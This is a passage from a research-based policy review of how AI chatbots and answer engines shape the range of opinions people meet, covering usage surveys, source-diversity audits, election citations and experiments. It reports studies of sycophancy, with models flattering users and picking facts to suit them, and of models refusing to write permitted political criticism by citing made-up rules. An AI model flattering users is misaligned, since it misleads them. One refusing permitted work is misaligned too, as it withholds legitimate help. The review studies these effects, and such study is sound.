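# Policy options for limiting opinion polarisation from AI chatbots and answer engines

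## How do chatbots and answer engines decide which opinions a person meets?

An answer engine is a system that answers a question in its own words, usually after searching the web. The term covers chatbots that can search, such as ChatGPT, and the AI summaries that Google and other companies place above their search results. A traditional search engine instead returns a ranked list of links, and the person opens some of them and forms a view. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, also distinguishes ranked links from direct replies in natural language in *User experiences of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Search* (2025).

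Critics fear that a few AI systems will lead everyone to the same few opinions, and also that each system will learn its user's opinions and repeat them back. Both fears arise from the form of the answer. In *The future of news*, a House of Lords committee observed that casual users' views on a topic may depend on whether the AI gives them one answer or several.

Ranked search results are an imperfect baseline for judging chatbots because they are not neutral either. *Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results* (2025) starts from the premise that ranking decisions can affect what people believe. In *From “Googling” to “Asking ChatGPT”*, a study for the research group AI Forensics, Çetin, Stanusch and Faddoul (2025) cite experiments in which biased results shifted the preferences of undecided voters after a single search. But readers of a ranked list can still scroll down to the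 lower-placed pages. A single answer does not necessarily leave people worse informed, however. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes randomised trials with 2,858 people in the UK, who learned about as much on political issues from a chatbot as from a search engine. That result concerns true and false claims, though, and a person can get every fact right and still meet only one opinion about what to do.

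### How many people use them

Most people do not get news from chatbots, but the share who do is growing. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10% of people across the countries it surveys use chatbots for news weekly, up from 7% a year earlier, and only 1% call AI their main source. Haner's *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an August 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which 15% of US adults said they get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025, and 65% said they never do. Ofcom's *News Report 2026* puts the share of UK adults who get news from chatbots at 21%.

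These figures measure different things. Ofcom asks about the past month and prompts people to count news they came across by chance, which raises its figures for every medium. The Reuters Institute asks about a week, and the trade paper Press Gazette points out that the institute's data show no rise in use for news in Britain or America. The rise Pew found in America may still be real. Five of the six percentage points came from people who answered "sometimes" and one from people who answered "often", and a weekly measure could easily miss a rise that is mostly in occasional use.

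AI summaries reach far more people, because they appear in search results without anyone having to choose them. Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, found that 59% of US adults see them often or extremely often, up from 45% in 2025, though some of the rise may come from people noticing them more. In an earlier survey, reported in Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026), 60% said they read them. Few of those searches will concern politics. According to the Reuters Institute, Google holds its summaries back from some searches for breaking news but shows them for broader questions related to the news. A question about the merits of a policy seems to be one of these broader questions.

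The figures are lower still for elections. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of US adults were asking chatbots for this information in October 2026, although about half of adults use chatbots for something. In Britain, the AI Security Institute estimated that 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote in 2024.

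Among people who place themselves very far to the left, 16% use chatbots for news, as do 15% of those very far to the right. The Reuters Institute attributes this partly to their greater interest in news. Use is also higher in the youngest group (17%) than in the oldest (5%). Very few people depend on chatbots, however. Ofcom found that only 5% of UK adults get their news solely through online intermediaries, a category that includes social media and search engines as well as AI tools. For now, any effect an answer engine has on a person's opinions comes alongside the influence of television, newspapers and friends.

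### Polarisation and narrowing

*Opinion polarisation* is a widening gap between people's positions on an issue. *Affective polarisation* is growing dislike between political camps, which can happen even when they agree on an issue such as housing. *Narrowing* is a reduction in the range of opinions that people meet or hold, whether or not camps move apart.

Narrowing does not always increase polarisation, as an invented example shows. Four people place themselves at 2, 4, 6 and 8 on a scale from 0 (abolish all rent control) to 10 (freeze every rent). The lower pair averages 3 and the upper pair 7, so the gap is 4. If all four read the same middling answer and move to 4, 5, 5 and 6, the gap falls to 1, but most of the variety in their opinions is lost. If each of them instead gets their own view back in a stronger form, and they move to 1, 3, 7 and 9, the gap grows to 6. The group still holds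 four different opinions in that case, but each person has met only one of them.

Fixing one of these harms can therefore worsen the other. If chatbots tell tenants and landlords different things, the obvious fix is to make them give everyone the same answer, but then nobody sees what that answer leaves out. If the problem is that all the models sound alike, policymakers might want more companies offering models with different leanings, but people may then pick the model that agrees with them.

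*Selective exposure* is people's tendency to seek information that agrees with what they already believe. In a *filter bubble*, software chooses content to fit what it has recorded about the user and hides the rest. Either can produce an *echo chamber*, where people mostly hear their own views repeated. Chatbots can also produce one through *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user, even when no other people are involved.

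Which harm is more likely depends on where in the system an opinion is added or left out. A product's training and standing instructions are largely the same for all users, so a slant in them pushes everyone in the same direction. The wording of the question and what the system has stored about the user differ from person to person.

### One question, step by step

People disagree about whether rent control works partly because they disagree about what "works" means. It could mean lower rents for people who already have a flat, or more flats for people who don't.

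The wording of a question can change which side a chatbot supports. Questions such as whether "rent stabilisation" protects families, or whether "rent controls" choke off building, already contain part of an answer. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of wording in *Framing the Narrative*, using matched pairs of questions on ten contentious topics. The questions in each pair differed only in a politically loaded term, such as "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants". Changing the term reversed the side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, and in 4.2% of pairs for three closed commercial models.

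The average shift was 0.74 points on a five-point scale. It rose to 1.14 points when the researchers built assumptions into the question, such as the strain that immigration puts on public services. That larger figure is harder to interpret because the opposing prompts made different claims, and a model may have agreed with a claim without changing its position on the policy. The 4.2% figure is probably the better guide to what most people meet, since most use commercial products. It is small, but not negligible for a system that answers very large numbers of questions.

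Users influence which opinions they meet by how they word a question, usually without knowing it. A slanted search query tends to bring up slanted pages, but it only selects among texts that other people have already written. In an answer engine, the wording can also change what the answer says.

**Training.** A model learns statistical patterns from an enormous body of text. Çetin and colleagues explain that the more often an idea appears in that text, the more likely it is to appear in the model's answers. The text leans towards English and Western points of view. If most of the training text on rent control comes from economics articles, and little comes from tenants or from cities outside the English-speaking world, the model will tend to frame the question as economists do. The developer decides which sources to include and in what proportions. Companies guard these proportions closely,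 even when they publish their models.

The next stage is **post-training**, in which the developer shapes how the model behaves by training it further on a smaller, curated set of examples and by having people choose which of several answers they prefer. Because the set is small, each example influences the model more than a page of the original training text does. A company can teach the model to stay out of political disputes, report what most experts think, or lay out the main positions, and a question about rent control would get a quite different answer under each approach. Sycophancy may also arise at this stage. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) notes that earlier research often blames training on human preferences, because people like answers that agree with them.

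The **system prompt** is a set of standing instructions that the company running the product gives the model before the user's question. That company may not be the one that trained the model. Adding one line, such as an instruction to present several positions on any disputed policy, could change every answer about rent control the same day, with no retraining. Çetin and colleagues cite a political shift in Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, as an example of how powerful the system prompt is. Users normally do not see the prompt, so they cannot easily tell whether a change in the answers reflects new evidence about rents or a new instruction.

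**Retrieval.** If the system searches the web, it still relies on a conventional search engine to find pages. Google explains in its guide for site owners that its AI features use pages that its ordinary ranking systems select from its ordinary search index. These features also use "query fan-out", in which the model writes several related searches and runs them at once. In Google's example, for a question about a lawn full of weeds, the model might also search for herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals.

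On a question about rent control, fan-out (the extra searches a model adds) could widen or narrow the range of views. If the model adds searches on housing supply and landlords' maintenance but none on evictions, that choice determines much of the answer before the model reads a page. The company controls the index, the ranking and the fan-out. Publishers also have some control, because they can keep a page out of the index or their site out of Google's AI features.

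In the **condensing** step, the system picks passages from the pages it has found and writes one text. This step departs furthest from the ranked list. Suppose six pages argue that rent control reduces building and two argue that it keeps poorer tenants in their homes. A list shows all eight, but a paragraph may give the two a sentence, reduce them to "some argue", or leave them out. Readers have little way to notice because, according to Çetin and colleagues, chatbots mostly offer few links or cite fewer than half of the pages they visit. Çetin and colleagues also warn that the answers tend to drop words such as "might" and "may", which can make a disputed finding sound settled.

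The Reuters Institute asked people in 27 countries how often they click through to the original news source. Of all respondents, 4% said they always or often do so from a chatbot, compared with 19% from search. These figures exaggerate the gap, because only 9% of people in those countries use chatbots for news at all. Among those users, the self-reported share is between 40% and 50%.

Filters may also block a question before it reaches the model or an answer before it reaches the user, so that the person sees no opinion at all. Companies have used them on election questions in particular. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) compared how models handled questions that named no party and showed no preference. Before the European elections, models answered "What are the best European Parliament parties?" by naming parties and even individual politicians.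 In the American case, they rarely named either. The questions themselves don't seem to explain that difference, and company policy is at least a plausible explanation.

Many chatbots now store facts about their users and use them in later conversations. A person who once mentioned being a landlord may ask a neutrally worded question about rent control months later and get an answer tailored to landlords. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues simulated this by placing short invented biographies before their questions. Every model with enough usable answers shifted towards the ideology stated in the biography, whether liberal or conservative. Stated ideology had a much larger effect than race, gender, age or education.

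Studies of memory itself have found similar effects, with exceptions. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* found that models agreed with users more when they had stored profiles of them, and mirrored a user's outlook more when they had more information about that user. Profiles did not have this effect on Meta's Llama 4 Scout, possibly because it was bad at building them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did not become more sycophantic with more context about the user. Newer models have since replaced both. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test for excessive personalisation in chatbots, found that switching memory on made replies more deferential and agreeable for very different kinds of users. Its prompt also told the model to act as the user's friend, which may explain some of the warmth.

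The company decides what a chatbot's memory keeps and when the model uses it. Users can often delete entries or turn memory off, but to correct a slanted answer this way, they would first have to suspect that someone else asking the same question would get a different answer.

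## Do answer engines draw on fewer sources and views than a web search?

Some answer engines cite far fewer pages than a Google results page lists, while others cite as many or more. Whether they also present fewer opinions is much less certain, because most audits count websites, not opinions. *Source diversity* is how many publishers an answer draws on, and how evenly. *Viewpoint diversity* is how many of the existing positions on a question the answer presents, and how fairly. One answer about rent control could cite eight publishers that all oppose it, while another could present four positions from a single encyclopedia article.

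### How many sources an answer cites

*Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) sent 11,000 real Google queries, 1,000 on each of 11 topics, to five systems: ordinary Google search, Google's AI summaries (AI Overviews), OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with and without web search, and Perplexity's search service paired with a Grok model. The median Google results page listed 10 links. GPT with search cited a median of 3 sources per answer, AI Overviews 4 and Perplexity 6.

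Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, found almost no gap in the number of sources. They ran 11,500 queries in December 2025, and AI Overviews and Google's Gemini model both cited slightly more sources than the Google page had links. Their result for AI Overviews differs from Huang and colleagues' partly because the two studies counted differently. Google showed an overview for only 58% of Huang and colleagues' queries, and their median seems to count the rest as zero. When an overview appeared, it cited 7 sources on average. Grossman and colleagues counted only queries for which all three systems returned sources.

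The results for OpenAI's models vary even more. In *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of GPT-4o on 4,706 queries. The version that always searches consulted an average of 4 pages, and the version for which searching is optional consulted fewer than one. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) typed 712 questions on politics, health and the environment into the public chat websites. ChatGPT gave an average of 14.7 sources overall and about 10 for questions on politics.

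| Audit | Google links | AI Overviews | OpenAI with search | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues (medians) | 10 | 4 | 3 | – | 6 |
| Kirsten and colleagues (averages) | about 10 | 9 | under 1 to 4 | 9 | 14 |
| Grossman and colleagues (averages) | 8.8 | 9.2 | – | 9.7 | – |
| Allaham and Diakopoulos (averages) | – | – | 14.7 | 7.3 | 7.9 |

The figures of 3 and 14.7 come from different products. Huang and colleagues tested a small model through OpenAI's developer interface, mostly with short factual queries. Allaham and Diakopoulos used the public ChatGPT website because earlier research had found that its answers differ from those given through the developer interface. Their figure is probably the better guide to what ChatGPT users see today. But they turned on web search for every question, and ChatGPT may cite no sources when it answers without searching.

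A long list of citations also does little for a reader who never opens it. Google displays three of an overview's sources and hides the others behind a button. Pew Research Center found in 2025 that Google users clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits when a summary appeared and in 15% when none did (cited in Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026, *The Rise of AI Search*). The same study, also cited by Huang and colleagues, found that users clicked on a source cited inside the summary in only 1% of visits.

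The summaries may not have caused all of that drop. In Aral and colleagues' data, Google answered 60% of questions with an overview but only 12% of searches for a particular website, and people looking for a website have to click to get there. Pew's 1% and the 40% to 50% in the Reuters Institute's survey aren't directly comparable, because Pew counted individual visits to Google and the institute asked chatbot news users about their habits.

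### Which sources they cite

Answer engines mostly cite different pages from the ones Google lists. Huang and colleagues compared the 100 websites that each system cited most. GPT with search had about 40 sites in common with Google's ordinary results, and AI Overviews had about 81. These counts correspond to overlap scores of about 25% and 68%, calculated by dividing the number of sites on both lists by the number on either.

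Grossman and colleagues compared individual pages for each query and found only 18% overlap between AI Overviews and Google's links. But in a sample of 100 queries, Google's search results overlapped even less with Bing's than with those of Google's own AI products. Low overlap is therefore poor evidence of narrowing, and could even widen the range of sources for someone who reads both the summary and the links below it. Kirsten and colleagues found that 53% of the websites behind AI Overviews were missing from Google's top ten results, and 27% from its top hundred.

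GPT with search also cited different kinds of sources from Google. Encyclopedias and other reference works made up 27% of its citations, compared with about 11% of Google's links. Social media and forums made up 0.1% of its citations, compared with 13% of Google's links. It cited news sites more often than Google. On rent control, leaving out forums would remove much rumour, but also many of the places where tenants and small landlords describe their own experience.

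The audits conflict on whether AI search favours large websites. Aral and colleagues ran about 11,400 queries in up to 243 countries in 2024 and 2025. They found that AI Overviews linked more often to the 1,000 busiest sites than ordinary results did, and less often to the smallest. Grossman and colleagues found the reverse, with the 1,000 most popular sites supplying 37.8% of the links in ordinary Google results, 36.5% of the sources in AI Overviews and 27.9% of Gemini's. Kirsten and colleagues also found that most AI systems cited less popular sites.

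The teams used different popularity rankings, and Aral and colleagues counted every site missing from their ranking in the smallest group. According to their supplement, 23.3% of domains in AI Overviews and 21.2% in ordinary results were missing. This doesn't fit well with their main finding, although that finding averages over searches and these percentages may not. The difference for AI Overviews is small either way. The evidence of a move towards smaller sites is stronger for Gemini.

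OpenAI's models concentrate their news citations on a few outlets much more than Google's or Perplexity's do. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed 366,087 citations that 12 models gave to real users in spring 2025, 9% of which were to news outlets. Twenty outlets received 67.3% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, and Reuters alone received 22.8%. The top twenty received 31.9% at Google and 28.5% at Perplexity. Yang did not run the same questions through ordinary search, which earlier audits had also found to favour a few outlets. The three companies' models cited rather different outlets, so their users are not all directed to the same few.

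Yang also found that right-leaning outlets made up at most 1.2% of news citations for any company, while left-leaning outlets made up 14.5% to 26.3%. Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited more right-leaning and centrist sources, and fewer left-leaning ones, than Google's ordinary results. Both findings can be true, because an overview can be less left-leaning than the links beneath it and still cite very few right-leaning outlets.

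The studies also define a source's politics differently. Yang classified outlets by the politics of the Twitter users who share them, which puts CNN and the Guardian in the centre. Aral and colleagues used the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, which cover only about a fifth of the websites in their data. A source's politics is only a rough guide to the politics of the answer, so tests of a model's own lean have to examine the answer's text.

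Counting websites can also overstate how many independent views an answer draws on. Allaham and Diakopoulos ran the cited pages through a program that detects machine-written text, and it flagged about 16% of those it could read. It flagged 27.8% for Microsoft's Copilot and 7.3% for ChatGPT. If a few models wrote most of the flagged pages, ten publishers may present fewer than ten independent views.

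### What reaches the answer

An answer engine can cite a page without using its content. Huang and colleagues split a sample of answers into individual claims and checked which of the cited pages supported each one. In AI Overviews, pages from social media and forums supported the text 22 percentage points less than other cited pages did, while Wikipedia was 5 points above average. A forum thread can therefore be listed as a source even though the answer includes very little of the opinion in it. Such a thread may also have been repetitive or off topic, which their method cannot detect.

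The same audit found less hedging in answers that used web search. Tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 2.5% of the words that GPT wrote without searching, 1.5% when it searched and 1.0% in AI Overviews. Perplexity's figure was 2.2%, only slightly lower than GPT's without search.

This is weaker evidence of false certainty than it may seem, because the comparison is with a model answering from memory, and a model that has just looked up a date has less reason to write "perhaps". Words such as "always" also became rarer, by 30% in GPT with search and by half in AI Overviews, so the paper overstates how well confident language was preserved. Confident words did become more common relative to tentative ones, rising from 39 per 100 to 49. Finding out whether an answer dropped the "may" from a disputed claim about rents would require comparing the answer with its source page.

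Kirsten and colleagues' audit is one of two that tried to measure the range of content directly. They had a language model list the concepts that came up for each query across all the systems, then checked how many each system covered. Google's ten search results covered 78% on average, and the answer engines covered between 71% and 78%. On the queries where the systems agreed least, many of them vague or ambiguous, Google's search results covered 67% and AI Overviews 55%. The researchers counted only the titles and snippets of Google's results, so a person who opened the pages would find more. Covering more concepts doesn't necessarily mean covering more opinions, because a concept such as "housing supply" can appear in arguments for or against rent control.

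Aral and colleagues measured "response variety" by calculating how far apart in meaning the pieces of a result are. For Google the pieces were the snippets on the first page, and for an AI Overview they were its sentences or bullet points. The overviews had less variety in every category of query. But the sentences of one text on one subject are usually closer in meaning than snippets from ten unrelated pages, even if each sentence presents a different position, so one would expect the same result from any well-organised summary, including a balanced one.

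Yes-or-no questions come closer to measuring opinions. Kirsten and colleagues took such questions from real chatbot conversations and labelled each response yes, no or mixed. The answer engines gave a mixed response 26% of the time. Google's ten results all had the same label for only 16% of the questions, so someone who read the whole list would usually have seen some disagreement.

Much of that disagreement had nothing to do with values. Asked whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre, AI Overviews answered no, then yes five minutes later. Depending on the system, between 9% and 27% of answers changed in this way within five minutes, even with randomness turned down where possible. Two people asking the same policy question could get opposite answers by chance, which is a different problem from everyone getting the same answer.

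Grossman and colleagues tested 1,000 contested questions. They found that 33.4% of the AI Overviews opened with a yes or no, on matters such as whether to restrict meat consumption to reduce global warming. Gemini did so in 5.6% of its answers. The answers that opened this way may have presented both sides further down. The two products come from the same company and run on related models, so the gap suggests that a one-sided opening is more a design choice than a necessary feature of written answers.

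None of these teams listed the positions people hold on a set of political questions and counted how many appeared in each answer and on each search page. Huang and colleagues recommend audits of political queries that label the stance of each source. Their own queries date from about 2018, and only one of their 11 topics was politics and news. Aral and colleagues' seven categories include health and shopping but not politics. Newer models have also replaced the ones tested, which were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The audits are reasonably good evidence that answer engines choose sources differently from Google, but they don't establish whether people meet fewer opinions.

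### Election questions

Two investigations before the American midterm elections of November 2026 looked at partisan websites that pass as local news. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, published the first in *Politico Magazine* in September. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), NewsGuard collected 168 answers from seven chatbots, using prompts connected with six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites. It found that 48.2% of them cited at least one of these sites, and only one answer identified a site as partisan. In 7.7% of answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

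ChatGPT cited these sites most often, in 70.8% of its answers, and Grok least often, in 29.2%. These percentages fit 24 answers per chatbot, which would make the gap ten answers. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard linked this difference to the progressive networks publishing more often. The two figures add up to the overall rate of 48.2%, so no answer cited sites from both sides.

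The prompts concerned subjects connected with these particular sites, so the rates do not show what share of all election answers cite partisan sites. NewsGuard also sells a browser extension that displays its ratings inside chatbots. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes NewsGuard's researchers, who wrote that voters "are unknowingly being served partisan talking points". The audit's figures support the claim that chatbots cite partisan sites, but they do not measure how often the sites' arguments appeared in the answers or whether any voter believed them.

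In October, the broadcaster NPR published similar results in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026). When NPR asked about close races for the House of Representatives, ChatGPT cited a network of sites posing as local news, while Google's products did not promote them. ChatGPT cited the sites in 19 responses, about half of those in the test, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026).

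One of the sites, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the same Democratic candidate. When NPR asked which candidates in that Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put him first and linked to the Beacon. Each of the ten candidates in the network had a second site, which published opinion articles urging people to vote for that candidate. An audit that counts publishers would count each candidate's two sites as separate sources, even though they present the same view.

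### When a model refuses

A model can also narrow the range of views by declining to write something. For its report *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI to write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. The models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% of requests about countries that restrict it. *An Export We Don't Want*, by Board member Suzor, lists Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States as the countries that permit it, and Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey as those that restrict it.

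The requests came from an internet address in Australia, where such criticism is legal. Some models' replies cited a supposed rule against criticising named leaders, but these models wrote the flyer when the leader was Donald Trump or King Charles. The Board could not determine the cause. The training data may contain less criticism of these governments, developers may have added restrictions, or the models may have learned to be cautious about requests that could endanger someone.

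The gap was in requests to produce campaign material. When the Board asked for an opinion on whether to support or protest against a government, refusal rates did not differ significantly between the two groups. The models that answered were more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive countries, but they often cited the risk to the protester. The Board used a small number of prompts and did not compare the models with a search engine. Governments have also demanded that search companies remove results, so the study does not establish that chatbot users see less criticism of these governments than people searching the web.

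Answers may also depend on the language of the question. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes a study published in *Nature* in May by scholars at American universities. When asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT replied that it is not generally considered one, but in Chinese it replied that this depends on the definition of democracy. The scholars found that text influenced by governments can shape a model's answers in the language of that text, but they found no evidence that any government had set out to do this.

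## Do chatbots drive people's opinions apart or together?

A chatbot can drive opinions apart or together, depending on whether it pulls everyone towards the same position. Suppose two groups hold opinions at 3 and 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, and one conversation moves each person a tenth of the way towards another position, which depends on the chatbot. The table shows the result for three invented chatbots.

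| Chatbot | Camp that began at 3 | Camp that began at 7 | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Pulls everyone towards 5 | 3.2 | 6.8 | 3.6 | 5 |
| Pulls everyone towards 2 | 2.9 | 6.5 | 3.6 | 4.7 |
| Pulls each camp towards its own end of the scale | 2.7 | 7.3 | 4.6 | 5 |

If everyone moves a tenth of the way towards one shared position, the gap between camps shrinks by a tenth, wherever that position lies. So a researcher who measures only the gap can't tell a balanced chatbot from a partisan one. Measuring the average opinion, or how far each camp moves, shows the difference. For example, a chatbot that pulls everyone a tenth of the way towards 2 moves a camp at 7 by half a point but a camp at 3 by only a tenth of a point.

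A chatbot can push opinions together and apart at the same time, for instance by giving everyone much the same facts in a tone that flatters each user's opinion. Many experiments isolate one of these effects by instructing a model to agree, disagree or persuade. Their results are weaker evidence about the chatbots most people use, which have no such instructions.

### What people ask

Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, tested whether people ask more one-sided questions in a chat than in a search box. They had 115 Americans research universal health care, student debt relief or federal funding for "sanctuary cities", which limit cooperation with immigration enforcement. Some used a plain search engine, and others used a chatbot running on a 2023 version of GPT-4, with or without links to its sources. Every system drew on the same balanced collection of 47 documents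 on each topic.

One study measured the share of each person's queries that favoured their existing view, minus the share that went against it. The difference was 1.5 percentage points for web search, 15 for a chatbot without links and 16 for a chatbot with them. But participants made only 3.4 queries each on average, so the gap between chatbot and search users was roughly half a query per person. Chatbot users' stated attitudes changed no more than search users' did, and their essays on the topic were equally one-sided.

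Sharma and colleagues still saw some polarisation in how people rated two new articles afterwards. On a five-point scale, search users agreed with the article on their own side 0.8 points more than with the opposing one, while chatbot users agreed with it about 1.8 points more. That is a large effect for a session of about 20 minutes. But each group had only about 40 people, and their positions on the topic itself had not moved, so this is weak evidence that chatbots drive people's opinions apart.

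Search users were also selective, but in what they clicked. On average, they opened 4.5 links to articles that agreed with them and 3.3 to articles that did not, so counting only their queries makes them look more open-minded than they were. Chatbot users have no list of links to pick from, so they may do some of this choosing through the wording of their questions.

In a second study, Sharma and colleagues gave some people a chatbot that took their side and others one that opposed them. The imbalance in queries was 43% with the agreeing chatbot, 16% with a neutral one and 12% with the opposing one, though the difference between the last two could be chance. The opposing chatbot had more effect on the essays, where the surplus of arguments for the writer's own side fell from 35% to 16%, a result at the edge of statistical significance. People recognised that the opposing chatbot was biased,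 but they did not rate the agreeing one as significantly more biased than the neutral one.

### Chatbots that agree with their users

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) later measured opinions more directly in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, running three experiments with 3,285 people on gun control, abortion, immigration and universal health care. Participants talked to a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them or an ordinary model. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised people's certainty by 4.04 points. The challenging chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme.

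The ordinary GPT-4o model did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, although the researchers had predicted it would. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a chatbot built to flatter can make people's attitudes more extreme, but much weaker evidence that standard products already do so. The conversations were also brief, so the model had little chance to build a stored profile of its user.

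Rathje and colleagues then tested the effects of flattery and facts separately. A chatbot that supplied facts on the user's side produced more extreme attitudes than one that supplied facts against it. When the chatbots supplied no facts, whether they agreed or disagreed with users made no difference to how extreme users' attitudes were. Validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. A company could therefore remove compliments from its chatbot's answers and leave most of the polarising effect in place, if the facts in those answers were still selected to suit the user.

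Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, explain mathematically why selected facts can mislead even a careful reasoner. Suppose a tenant thinks there is a 50% chance that rent control keeps most poorer people in their homes, and that a supporting case is twice as likely to turn up if this is true as if it is false. If somebody picks three cases at random and all three support the theory, the odds rise from 1:1 to 8:1, and the tenant's confidence rises from 50% to 89%. But a chatbot that looks only for supporting cases might find three whether or not the theory is true. In that case, the three cases are not evidence for the theory, and the tenant's confidence should stay at 50%.

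Batista and Griffiths tested the idea with a puzzle in which people tried to work out the rule behind a set of numbers. Users of an unmodified GPT model became 5.4 points more confident on average, and the model affected them in much the same way as one told to supply confirming examples. This suggests a risk from ordinary chatbots that the experiments on gun control and abortion did not show. However, most people have already heard arguments against their view of abortion, whereas they have heard none against their guess about the numbers, so the puzzle may be a better model of obscure policy questions than of famous ones.

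*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), an experiment on one such question, supports the same conclusion. It gave people information for or against ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates by preference, and varied whether the AI's tone was neutral or highly sycophantic. The slant of the information strongly affected attitudes, and the tone had a smaller effect. People who had already heard of ranked-choice voting were less susceptible to both.

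*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes in full the trials that the AI Security Institute summarised. In one trial, with 1,711 people, the researchers told GPT-4o to support whatever its user already believed. Participants' beliefs changed no differently from those of people using the ordinary model.

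The trial also found no effect on extremism, but the researchers only counted a change in extremism if someone crossed the midpoint of the scale, so a move from mild to strong support for a policy would not count. Participants were also checking factual claims, where a flattering model probably has less influence than on questions of values. The trial is useful evidence about misinformation, but it does not contradict Rathje and colleagues' finding about extreme attitudes.

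There is less evidence on affective polarisation, the dislike between political camps. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied quarrels between individuals and found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than other people did. After a single conversation with a sycophantic model, participants were less willing to take responsibility for a dispute and repair it. Iyer reports that sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. The experiments did not test whether the same happens between political camps, though it plausibly could.

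### What ordinary chatbots do

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) is the broadest test of a chatbot not instructed to flatter or oppose. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, including investing money, sharing it with a stranger, forecasting the stock market and supporting a public policy. For each decision, people first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to no chatbot, an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one, and recorded their final choice. They measured polarisation as the gap between the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions.

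The ordinary chatbot narrowed this gap by a modest 0.22 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely choices normally vary. The gap shrank significantly in 10 of the 30 tasks and grew significantly in one. Conlon and Schwardmann used a lenient threshold for individual tasks, so about three of the 30 results would look significant by chance, but ten in the same direction is still a clear pattern. Of the 249 researchers they asked for a prediction, 82% expected the chatbot to widen the gap.

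The chatbot narrowed the gap even though it was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that even a slanted answer can contain something the user had not considered, and that a new objection may sway the user more than another familiar reason to agree. In tasks with a correct answer, people who used the chatbot became more accurate, which fits this explanation.

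When the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic, most of the extra arguments favoured the user's view, and the gap narrowed less. Even then, it was not significantly wider than with no chatbot. This differs from the result for validating chatbots on gun control and abortion, perhaps because of the topics. People deciding how to invest have less reason to defend their first thought than people whose party has a position on guns. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and non-moral tasks, or between objective and subjective ones, but few of their tasks involved party loyalty.

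Their measure also has the limitation described in the opening table. For example, the gap between cautious and bold investors would shrink whether the chatbot gave balanced advice or nudged everyone towards buying shares. The result is good evidence that chatbots don't always confirm people in their own opinions, but much weaker evidence on whether they lead everyone to the same few opinions.

People may dislike contradiction without wanting more and more praise. Rathje and colleagues found that people consistently chose agreeable chatbots over disagreeable ones and considered the agreeable ones unbiased. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people rated the extra-sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. These results are compatible because the ordinary chatbot was already fairly agreeable. Companies may therefore have a reason to keep some sycophancy but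 not to keep increasing it.

### Simulated users

The best-known claim that chatbots bring people together comes from Burn-Murdoch's *Financial Times* analysis, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*. It reported that the main chatbots nudge people away from extreme positions, with Grok pulling towards the centre-right and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek towards the centre-left. The chatbots also almost never endorsed conspiracy theories about rigged elections or vaccines. According to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), the analysis appeared on 28 March 2026 and drew on the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey.

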